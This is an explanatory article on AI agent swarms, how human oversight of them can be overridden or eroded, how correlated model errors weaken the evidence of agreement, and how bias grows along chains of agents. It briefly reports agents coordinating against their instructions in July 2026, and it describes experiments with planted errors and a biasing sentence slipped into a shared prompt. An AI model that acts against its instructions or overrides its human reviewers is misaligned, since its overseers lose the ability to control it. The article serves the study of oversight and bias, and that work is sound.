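# Whether groups of AI agents can override or erode human judgment, and how they reinforce their own biases

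## What is an agent swarm, and where does human judgment come in?

An agent swarm is a group of AI programs that work on a task in parallel and pass results to one another. Each program runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and governments use swarms to write software, analyse documents and prove theorems, and people increasingly receive their advice, approve their actions or are affected by the results. One worry is that agents that read one another's output may strengthen a mistake or prejudice that one of them introduced. Another is that the people in charge may stop judging for themselves, either because so many agents agree or because nobody can keep up with them.

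### From one agent to many

Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering, an agent keeps working in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent by this loop, in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts over. Software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's text into actions such as a search or a file edit and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can also halt the loop until a person approves the next action. Here, verbs like "plan" and "agree" describe an agent's output. According to Reid and colleagues, an agent "plans" when it produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

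In a multi-agent system, the outputs of several agents feed into one another or into a joint result. A swarm is a multi-agent system with many agents working in parallel. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, reports that programmers use the word for coordinated teams with specialised roles. Unlike a swarm of ants or starlings, these teams often have a leader. This agent, called the orchestrator, splits up the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. In other designs, no agent coordinates the others, and they all read from and write to a shared store.

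A system's communication structure is the set of links that determine which agents can read which others' output. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), Orogat, Rostam and Mansour write it as a set of ordered pairs of agents, C ⊆ A × A, where A is the set of all agents. If (a, b) means that b can read a's output, the number of pairs roughly indicates how much influence can flow. The table counts the pairs for 15 agents, the number used for the tree in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026). The star comes from the list of common structures in *ST-EVO* (2026).

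| Structure | Who reads whose output | Pairs among 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nobody; a vote combines the answers at the end | 0 |
| Tree (rows of 8, 4, 2 and 1) | Each agent above the bottom row reads the two below it | 14 |
| Star | A central agent reads all the others, and they read it | 28 |
| Chain | Each agent reads every agent before it | 105 |
| Everyone to everyone | Each agent reads all the others | 210 |

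The last figure is n(n − 1) for n agents, so it grows with the square of the group's size. With 10,000 agents it would be just under 100 million.

Swarms also differ in who decides which agent works next. Orogat and colleagues had a planner and three specialists (flights, hotels and budget) plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York on $500, using different software each time. In one version, the developer had fixed the order beforehand. In another, the planner delegated to the specialists as it went along, and the researchers could not retrieve the internal prompts it used to do so, so anyone checking how the agents reached their plan would have had to work without them.

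### One request, from start to approval

Defra, the UK's environment department, tested a small system of this kind on farming policy documents in January and February 2025. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes an orchestrator that directed three specialist agents. A critique agent judged clarity, structure and tone, a gap analysis agent looked for missing information, and an ambiguity agent flagged vague language and unclear requirements.

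Suppose an official uses Defra's procedure to check a draft that requires farmers who accept a grant to restore their hedgerows "within a reasonable time". The orchestrator might first call the ambiguity agent, which flags the phrase. All the agents share the full conversation history, so the gap analysis agent has access to that flag and may add that the draft also names no inspector. The orchestrator chooses the next specialist based on the discussion so far, and a cap on tool calls keeps the run from continuing indefinitely. A human reviewer then reads the analysis and either approves it or sends it back for more work.

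The reviewer in this set-up approves an analysis, and officials still decide what to do about hedgerows. Because the specialists read each other's work, their readings of the draft are not fully independent, even if all three complain about the same phrase.

Defra's *Use AI patterns* recommends the approach on the ground that several specialists tend to produce richer analysis than one agent. The evidence for that is thin, because the team tested two variants of Claude and had not yet worked out how to measure the quality of the analysis. Four agents that take turns are also a very small swarm, if they are one at all, but the example is useful for showing the basic parts of a swarm.

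### Present scale

Later systems are much bigger. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* described how the programmer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code. The job took eleven days from the first change to the merge.

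In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question open for roughly 90 years about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached a proof that the equations can break down about 88 hours after the first agents started. The effort took 2.7 million messages, an average of about 500 a minute. A person reading nonstop at ten seconds a message would need about ten months to read them all.

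People still steered this run. The researchers chose the problem and gave some groups the versions that call for a proof and others the versions that call for a disproof. When agents solved a related question, the researchers moved more of them onto Navier–Stokes, and later they used another AI tool to carry the best ideas from group to group. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes one of the researchers, Dan Roberts, comparing the team to a bumble bee cross-pollinating the groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* rightly describes the agents as both autonomous and under the mathematicians' direction.

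Anthropic went further two months later. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove and some material from an earlier proof, and divided the agents into a lead and helpers. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, and an automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

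Mathematics suits agent swarms because the proof checker Lean can verify each step of a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the agents' agreement. There is no such checker for a farming policy. Even in mathematics, Quanta Magazine points out, a person must confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one mathematicians meant to prove.

### Where a person can judge

Human judgment can enter at four points: when someone sets the task, reads the advice, approves the action or reviews the run afterwards.

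The first is easy to underrate. Defra's specialist agents looked for gaps, vagueness and poor style, but none was assigned to check whether a policy treats small farms fairly. Whoever wrote the roles set those limits before any agent ran.

People usually read the orchestrator's summary of what the other agents produced, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. An official then decides whether to approve the result, which matters more for a payment than for an analysis because a payment is harder to withdraw. Defra's *Working with AI agents* tells teams to keep a human approval step before anything writes to a system. It also recommends logging each step an agent took, so that people can later find where a wrong answer came from. This helps teams correct the next run, but may come too late for a farmer who has already received a letter based on the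 wrong answer.

Engineers and lawyers describe some of these differences with terms that spread through the debate on autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty used them in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can step in. Defra's reviewer was in the loop, while OpenAI's researchers were on the loop, since they redirected groups of agents without approving each step. In the Fermat run, software also did most of the watching.

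These labels describe a person's formal position, and someone can hold the position without doing much judging. Human judgment can fail through override or erosion. In an override, the agents' decision takes effect even though the responsible people decided otherwise or made no decision. Defra's system would have overridden its reviewer if it had published a revised policy that the reviewer had sent back. A wrongly set permission is enough to cause an override without any ill will, although in July 2026 agents also coordinated against their instructions. Erosion is slower. The reviewer still signs everything but reads less closely each month, relies on the agents' list of problems, and eventually loses the skill of finding problems unaided.

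The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology touches on both dangers in its guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, though it doesn't use the words "override" or "erode". It rules out critical decisions by agents "without human expert insight". It also warns people who set up agents not to keep automating responsibilities until software makes decisions that qualified people should make.

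An investigator can detect an override by comparing what people decided with what took effect, provided the logs are complete. Logs alone don't reveal erosion, because careful review of good work would also produce a log full of approvals. To detect erosion, someone has to test the reviewers, for instance by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

Scale and ownership make both harder to prevent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, an assumption that is harder to maintain at 500 messages a minute. Defra controlled every agent in its system, but where agents from different organisations interact, Reid and colleagues note, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover, and it may be unclear whose approval should have counted.

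### Three things called bias

A bias is a systematic tendency to favour one answer, option or group of people more than the evidence justifies. Researchers who study groups of agents use the word for at least three things, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

One is shared factual error, where a question has a right answer and several agents get it wrong in the same direction. For example, all three Defra specialists might misread a grant scheme's closing date. Researchers call errors correlated when models tend to be wrong on the same cases. They can measure this kind of bias by comparing the agents' answers with the right one.

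To test whether agents treat social groups unequally, a researcher compares cases that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the same grant application under two names that suggest different ethnic origins. If the agents rate one higher, they are biased, even if no one knows the correct rating.

The remaining kind is an arbitrary preference that becomes a convention. Agents that need a common label for a category of farm may all settle on the same one of ten equally good candidates. As with driving on the left, the choice isn't wrong and need not leave anyone worse off. It becomes a problem when the evidence supports the options equally but their consequences differ, as when agents that could recommend any of ten similar suppliers always recommend the same one.

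For each kind, it also matters whether a test measured one agent or the group. Individual bias is an agent's tendency to favor one option when it answers alone, and collective bias is the same tendency in the group's outcomes. As an invented example, suppose unbiased agents would choose A and B equally often. If an agent on its own picks A in 55% of runs, its individual bias is 5 percentage points. If groups of such agents settle on A in 80% of runs, the collective bias is 30 points. Bias amplification is this kind of increase as agents pass outputs to one another.

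### Why people give way

Psychologists were studying how group agreement affects a person's judgment long before AI agents existed. In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch placed one student at a time in a group whose other members were secretly working for him. Each member said aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched the length of another line. People who judged alone almost never made mistakes. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all named the same wrong line before the student's turn. The students went along with them in about a third of those rounds, and around three quarters of students did so at least once. When even one helper gave the right answer, students conformed far less often.

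Conformity means changing one's answer towards that of others, and in 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for it. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence. Under normative influence, a person wants approval or wants not to stand out, and may say one thing while believing another. Answering privately weakens normative influence but not informational influence. Yielding to informational influence is often sensible, because other people often know better. The majority in Asch's experiments were fellow students in the same room, so his figures do not transfer directly to a reviewer whose screen shows twenty agreeing agents.

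People can defer to a machine even without a majority behind it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. Heavy workload strengthens this bias, as does a machine's long record of reliability, which gives people less reason to check it.

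Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Defra's reviewer could make either. The ambiguity agent might flag a phrase that has a settled legal meaning, and the reviewer might have it rewritten. Or, if the draft gives farmers no way to appeal and no agent mentions it, the reviewer might miss it too while working through a long, orderly list of other faults.

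## When many agents agree, how much evidence is that?

Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If eleven such agents recommend the same thing, a reviewer can have close to eleven separate reasons to accept it, but if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement may be worth little more than one agent's recommendation. The reviewer may count eleven reasons in either case.

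### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member is right with the same probability, above one half. If the votes are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Eleven independent agents that are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority about 92% of the time, because the majority is wrong only when at least six of them err on the same question. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. When each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time.

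Two agents' votes are dependent, in the sense that matters here, if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely for a given right answer. Two agents that are good at a task will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that their votes are dependent.

Now suppose that on half of the questions all eleven agents give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half they answer independently. The majority is then right about 81% of the time, the average of 92% on the independent questions and 70% on the shared ones. Even a million such agents could not be right more than 85% of the time, because on half of the questions they are no better than one agent.

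Shared draws weaken unanimous verdicts the most as evidence. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous verdict from eleven independent agents is wrong about once in 11,000 cases. With the shared draws it is wrong about 29% of the time, hardly better than a single agent, because nearly all unanimous verdicts come from questions on which the agents share a draw. A vote of eight to three is better evidence in this example, because the agents can split only if they answered independently, and the eight are then right almost 99% of the time. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that unanimous approval can also be the weaker signal in a more general model, if agents' errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones.

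### Counting independent opinions

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent opinions. Take n estimates with the same variance, σ², and the same correlation, r, between any two of them. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 agents and r = 0.5, m is about 2. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so adding a million more agents would barely increase it.

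The formula applies to the average of equally correlated estimates, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a case that fits it well. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Even this figure can overstate how much evidence the group provides. If every model overstates every cost by a tenth, the average will too, and r may not reflect that shared error.

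For votes the formula is a rougher guide. In the example with shared draws, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.5, so the eleven should be worth 1.8 opinions. Yet their 81% accuracy lies between that of three independent agents (78%) and five (84%). Correlations between pairs cannot settle how a vote will turn out, as a small invented case shows. Agents A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions:

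| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both cases, each agent gets two questions wrong, and any two agents' errors are uncorrelated. But the majority is right on three questions in case 1 and only one in case 2.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicts that all of them would fail on 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No voting rule can help on such problems, because none of the models proposed the right answer.

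Question format also affects how often models fail together. When Chen gave models science questions with answer options, they never all got the same question wrong. Without the options, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong. Most tests of shared error use multiple choice, where a model can guess the right answer by luck, so they may understate how often agents that write free text fail together.

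### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison, using the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000 others. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had chosen wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, though, so even people answering independently would match more often than that.

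Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20% isn't all error, but if one model undervalues an applicant, the next employer's model probably will too.

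In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel reached 72% accuracy, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

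When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when at least one dissented. So unanimity among real models is evidence, unlike in the example with shared draws, but much weaker evidence than it seems. If the models were independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from sentences with no clear answer, since people disagreed about many of them. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent votes. People are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on tasks like these.

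Making a panel of models larger adds little evidence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

Many swarms use one agent to check another, as in the Bun project, where two reviewers read each file. For this arrangement the useful figure is how often both accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it as

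p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if they were independent, and about 10% if r were 0.36. Across 15 openly available models and five sets of claims, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. That figure depends on the difficulty of the claims, and stronger models may do better.

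### Where shared errors come from

Votes from copies of one model are the most strongly correlated. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. When they ran the same model several times, the median correlation between its runs was 1.00, and a majority vote over three runs barely improved accuracy. The median was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. These are "latent" correlations, which describe the tendencies behind the votes. They are higher than correlations in whether the agents' answers are right or wrong, so they should not be used in the formula for m. Li and Hai give a separate formula for the share of cases that an unlimited number of equally accurate agents would still get wrong. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 leaves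 an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for one agent.

Since Li and Hai gave every run the same instructions, copies with different roles or tools may differ more than this.

Models from different companies also share errors, partly because they learn from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between the two.

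More capable models share more errors, even across companies. Kim and colleagues found this, as did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Neither team established the cause, and Goel and colleagues call their analysis of causes preliminary.

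Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. An agent's approval is therefore weaker evidence when a similar agent did the work.

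A shared prompt can push agents toward the same answer, but it does not explain Kohli's result. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Shared sources can also lead agents to the same error. If twenty agents look up a grant's closing date on the same outdated page, they will all report the wrong date, however different their models are. Agents that read one another's messages also share those messages as a source, which may make a bias grow.

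Some of the errors that models appear to share may instead be errors in the answer key, which make every model look wrong at once. An audit in the study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

### Is there an "Inverse-Wisdom Law"?

Voting gives every agent the same weight, but in many swarms one agent reads what the others wrote and produces the final answer. In *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, Shehata and Li (2026) studied chains of three agents. The first gave an answer containing an error the researchers had planted, the second reviewed it, and the third wrote the final version. Shehata and Li tested twelve arrangements of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 12,804 trials on three benchmarks.

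One of their comparisons changes only the last agent. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, a Gemini agent supplied the error and a Claude agent reviewed it, catching it at least 98% of the time. The error still survived in 91.7% of trials when the last agent was Gemini, compared with 23.9% when it was Claude. A correct objection can thus be lost at the final step, and a person who reads only the final answer would not know that it had been raised.

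Shehata and Li's results don't fully support their conclusion that the last agent strictly determines the outcome. With Claude still as the last agent, replacing the Claude reviewer with Gemini raised the rate from 23.9% to 86.7%, so the reviewer mattered almost as much.

According to the "law", adding agents to groups dominated by certain model families also makes an error increasingly stable, until it is certain. The experiments could not show this, because every chain had three agents. The claim about larger groups rests on a derivation with a multiplier, the "attention latch factor", which reaches about 2 in the chains said to be worst.

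That multiplier looks like the result of a counting mistake. The last agent can keep an error after the reviewer objects to it or after the reviewer misses it, and a chain's error rate includes both kinds of trial. Shehata and Li define the rate for each kind as a conditional probability, which would need weighting by how often the reviewer objects. But in their results the two figures already add up to the total. For three Gemini agents on GAIA, 60.1% and 33.9% make 94.0%. Weighting them again gives too low a prediction, and the multiplier makes up the difference. Whenever the reviewer is right about half the time, the extra weighting alone produces a multiplier of about 2, even for a chain ending with Claude that kept the error in only 28.2% of trials.

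Groups of agents from the same model family don't always pass on errors, either. On one benchmark, three Claude agents passed on the planted error in 4.9% of trials, while three Gemini agents did so in every trial. Calling the finding a "law" overstates it, because it concerns planted errors in three-agent chains, but it is a good reason to test whichever agent writes the summary.

### Teams and their best member

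*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the wisdom of crowds": a group may outperform its average member or its best member, and it can do the first without doing the second. One often-repeated figure leaves the basis of comparison unclear. According to Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making*, researchers found that teams of language models perform 8 to 38% worse than their best individual member.

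The figure comes from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, by Pappu, El and colleagues (2026). They had teams of four different models discuss each problem for four rounds, using 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. In their detailed results, the gap is now 6.3 to 41.1%, but it is measured against a hypothetical member that is right whenever at least one of the four models is right. The table also compares the teams with the best real model.

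| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | At least one of four right | Team told who the expert is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 78% | 88.8% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 52% | 62.3% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 28% | 29% | 47.5% | 36% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 75% |

The team trailed the best model by two points or less on four benchmarks, a gap too small to mean much with 100 problems. It clearly lost only on MATH-500. Teams that were told which agent was the expert on each problem beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but the researchers had identified the expert using the answer key, which a team in real use wouldn't have.

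Another experiment by Pappu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Teams of agents ranked items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the moon, and one agent in each team received the experts' reasoning. The teams' errors were still 56% and 79% larger than that agent's. Telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help, because the others kept proposing compromises. Larger teams did worse. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small models from 2024, so newer ones may defer more sensibly.

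A simple majority vote is also often less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time on a test of Colombian law, and the best model was right 90.5% of the time. Kohli's panel roughly tied with its best judge on one set of sentences and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

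But an organisation may not know which model is best for a new kind of task. A vote then offers some protection against picking a poor one.

A group of agents does sometimes outperform every one of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges for online shopping data outperformed each of its judges, although its votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Chen found that when the members were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points, a small advantage that appeared in all 60 splits of the data. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), choosing models for their differences also reduced wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. These results don't settle how far such mixing works as a remedy.

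A group of agents is most useful when there is a way other than voting to identify the right answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, about 14 percentage points more than the majority got right. In Martin's Fermat run, the proof checker verified the proofs, so one valid proof of a step was enough, whatever the other 999 agents had produced. Defra's officials have no such checker, so if fourteen of fifteen agents misread a clause in a grant scheme, the one that read it correctly will be outvoted.

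## How does a small bias grow as it passes from agent to agent?

A small bias can grow when each agent reads the reasons given by earlier agents and treats them as new support for a view it already leaned towards. Researchers have seen this in chains of agents and in group discussions, but they have also seen groups end up less biased than their members. Groups can also form a preference that no member had at first, but in the experiments below at least some agents start with a slight bias.

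### How a preference grows in a chain

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, put four agents in a chain and measured how preferences changed from one agent to the next. They adapted 70 decisions from an earlier discrimination test by Anthropic, such as who should receive a kidney or a work visa, and turned each into a choice between three candidates of different age, gender and race. The earlier test asked about one person at a time, which revealed little because models tended to say yes to everybody.

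The first agent divides 100% among the three candidates and gives its reason. Each later agent reads the question and the reasons of all earlier agents, then gives its own percentages and reason.

In one run, DeepSeek-R1 agents considered three freelance writers, aged 50, 80 and 100, whose posts bordered on hate speech. A website had to decide whether to close their accounts, and the agents had to say which writer to prioritise. The first agent gave the 100-year-old 50%, citing her age and Hispanic background. The next agent gave her 60%, and the last two gave her 70%, with the same justification in much the same words. Her lead over the 50-year-old doubled, from 30 to 60 percentage points, although none of the agents had learned anything new about the writers.

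Whether a chain strengthens a preference depends on how each agent combines its own view with what it reads. Suppose that every agent, working alone, would give one candidate a lead of 10 points. If each agent adds half of its predecessor's lead to its own, the leads are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 points. More generally, if a is the lead an agent would give alone and w is the share it adds,

lead of agent t = a + w × (lead of agent t − 1).

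When w is below 1, the lead approaches a/(1 − w), which is 20 points here. When w is 1 or more, the lead keeps growing until one candidate has all the probability. But if each agent averages its own lead with its predecessor's, every lead stays at 10 points.

In Li and colleagues' basic chain, all four agents have the same file and run on the same model, so an agent that adds is counting the same evidence twice. Adding would make sense if the agents had separate evidence.

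### Measuring the growth

To average such changes over many decisions, Li and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics. They sort the probabilities of the k candidates from the smallest, p₁, to the largest, pₖ, and define

G = Σ (2l − k − 1)pₗ / (k − 1), where l runs from 1 to k.

G is 0 when all candidates have the same probability and 1 when one candidate has all the probability. With three candidates, G is p₃ − p₁, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities.

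In Li and colleagues' example, one agent gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a later one gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The formula yields 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for the first and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the second. Li and colleagues report 0.267 and 0.400 because they divide by k, which is 3, instead of k − 1. This mismatch does not affect the amplification ratio, which divides a later agent's Gini, averaged over all 70 decisions, by the first agent's. In this example, the ratio is 1.5 either way. A ratio above 1 means that the agents' preferences became more concentrated along the chain.

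With three candidates, the Gini depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest values, so (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) scores the same as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). It also doesn't show which candidate is in front. If one agent gives candidate A 60% and the next gives candidate C 60%, with 20% for each of the others, the Gini stays the same although the decision has changed.

### How much preferences grew

Li and colleagues ran the basic chain of four identical agents with eight models, all from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

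| Model | Gini, first agent | Gini, fourth agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

These figures divide by k, so multiplying them by 1.5 gives the average gap between the most and the least favoured candidate. With DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew moderately, from 20 to 28 percentage points, but with Gemini 1.5 Pro it shrank. In five of the seven models whose preferences grew, about half or more of the growth came when the second agent read the first agent's output.

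Giving the agents different professions did not prevent the growth. In a chain of a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant, concentration rose with every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li and colleagues also tried a chain with different functions, in which a judge decided, an analyst examined the case, a "reflector" evaluated the earlier reasoning and a summariser wrote the conclusion. The reflector lowered the concentration in six of the eight models, and in three of those it fell below the judge's level. The summariser then raised it again in all eight. A correction made in the middle of a chain can therefore be lost by the end, as also happened in Shehata and Li's chains.

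Li and colleagues conclude that more complex structures often make bias grow more, but their figures don't clearly show this. In a fully connected network of six agents, concentration rose with every model. But a plain chain of a judge, a doctor, an engineer and a summariser produced a higher ratio than that network with five of the eight models. A simpler comparison gives better evidence that reading more increases bias. With two DeepSeek models, preferences grew more when each agent read all the earlier reasons than when it read only its immediate predecessor's.

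Bias grew more in longer systems, but the growth slowed. When Li and colleagues connected four of the six-agent networks end to end, the ratio reached 2.4 with GPT-4o and 2.6 with GLM-4v. In all four models they tested this way, more than half of the increase came from the first network. Mixing models gave no special protection. After four networks, a mixture of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 1.44, which was between the ratios for DeepSeek-R1 alone (1.20) and GPT-4o-mini alone (2.04).

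### Is it discrimination or growing confidence?

A rising Gini shows only that the agents put more of their probability on one candidate. That could be discrimination, but it could also be growing confidence in a defensible choice. In the kidney case, where the patients are 50, 80 and 90, Qwen-Max agents gave the 50-year-old an 80% probability at the start of the chain and 90% at the end, because he would probably live longest with the transplant. People disagree about how much age should count in such a decision, but it is relevant.

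Other features of the test also make its results harder to interpret. The prompts tell the agents to consider age, race and gender, so an agent that does so is following instructions. In a hiring case, only one candidate's file mentions launching a diversity initiative, and the agents cited this as a reason to choose that candidate. In the case of the three writers, it is unclear whether the agent that "prioritises" someone is choosing to close her account first or to spare it. A cleaner test would swap only the names, ages and genders between otherwise identical files.

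Li and colleagues report a pattern that looks more like discrimination. Over the 70 decisions, the final agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents chose younger people, women and Black people more often. If the chain had only enlarged random fluctuations, the favoured group should have varied from case to case, so the consistency suggests that the model had a systematic preference. But the result comes from one model, and the preference for youth may partly reflect cases like the kidney transplant. We also cannot tell from the last agent's choices alone how much of the preference the first agent already had.

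Li and colleagues also tested whether a seemingly harmless text can set off this growth. In their test, three equally qualified people aged 40, 60 and 90 apply for a US work visa. In the run printed in the paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent gave them 40%, 30% and 30%, with the explanation that it had no valid reason to prefer anyone. The researchers then added the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society" to the prompt. With that sentence added, the first agent gave 60%, 30% and 10%, and the three agents after it all gave 70%, 20% and 10%.

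Li and colleagues call the sentence neutral, but it praises the young, and the prompt told the agents to consider it. The agents explained that they were following this instruction and that real visa decisions may not discriminate by age. Most of the change also happened before any agent had read another's response. The sentence widened the gap between the youngest and the oldest applicant from 10 to 50 points, and the chain added only 10 more. This single case mainly shows how much one sentence in a shared document can sway an agent. A swarm that retrieves background material from the web would encounter many such sentences.

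### Stereotypes in group discussions

Bias is easier to recognise when a question has a right answer. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used questions that nobody can answer from the information given, such as who got drunk at an office outing when the text does not say how much anyone drank. The right answer is "unknown", and the two other options each express a stereotype. Usually four agents answered separately, then discussed the question for up to four rounds.

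In their most quoted results, communication produced new bias in up to 70% of cases, spread it to over 80% of agents and amplified stereotypes more than threefold. These figures are the maximums of three different measures.

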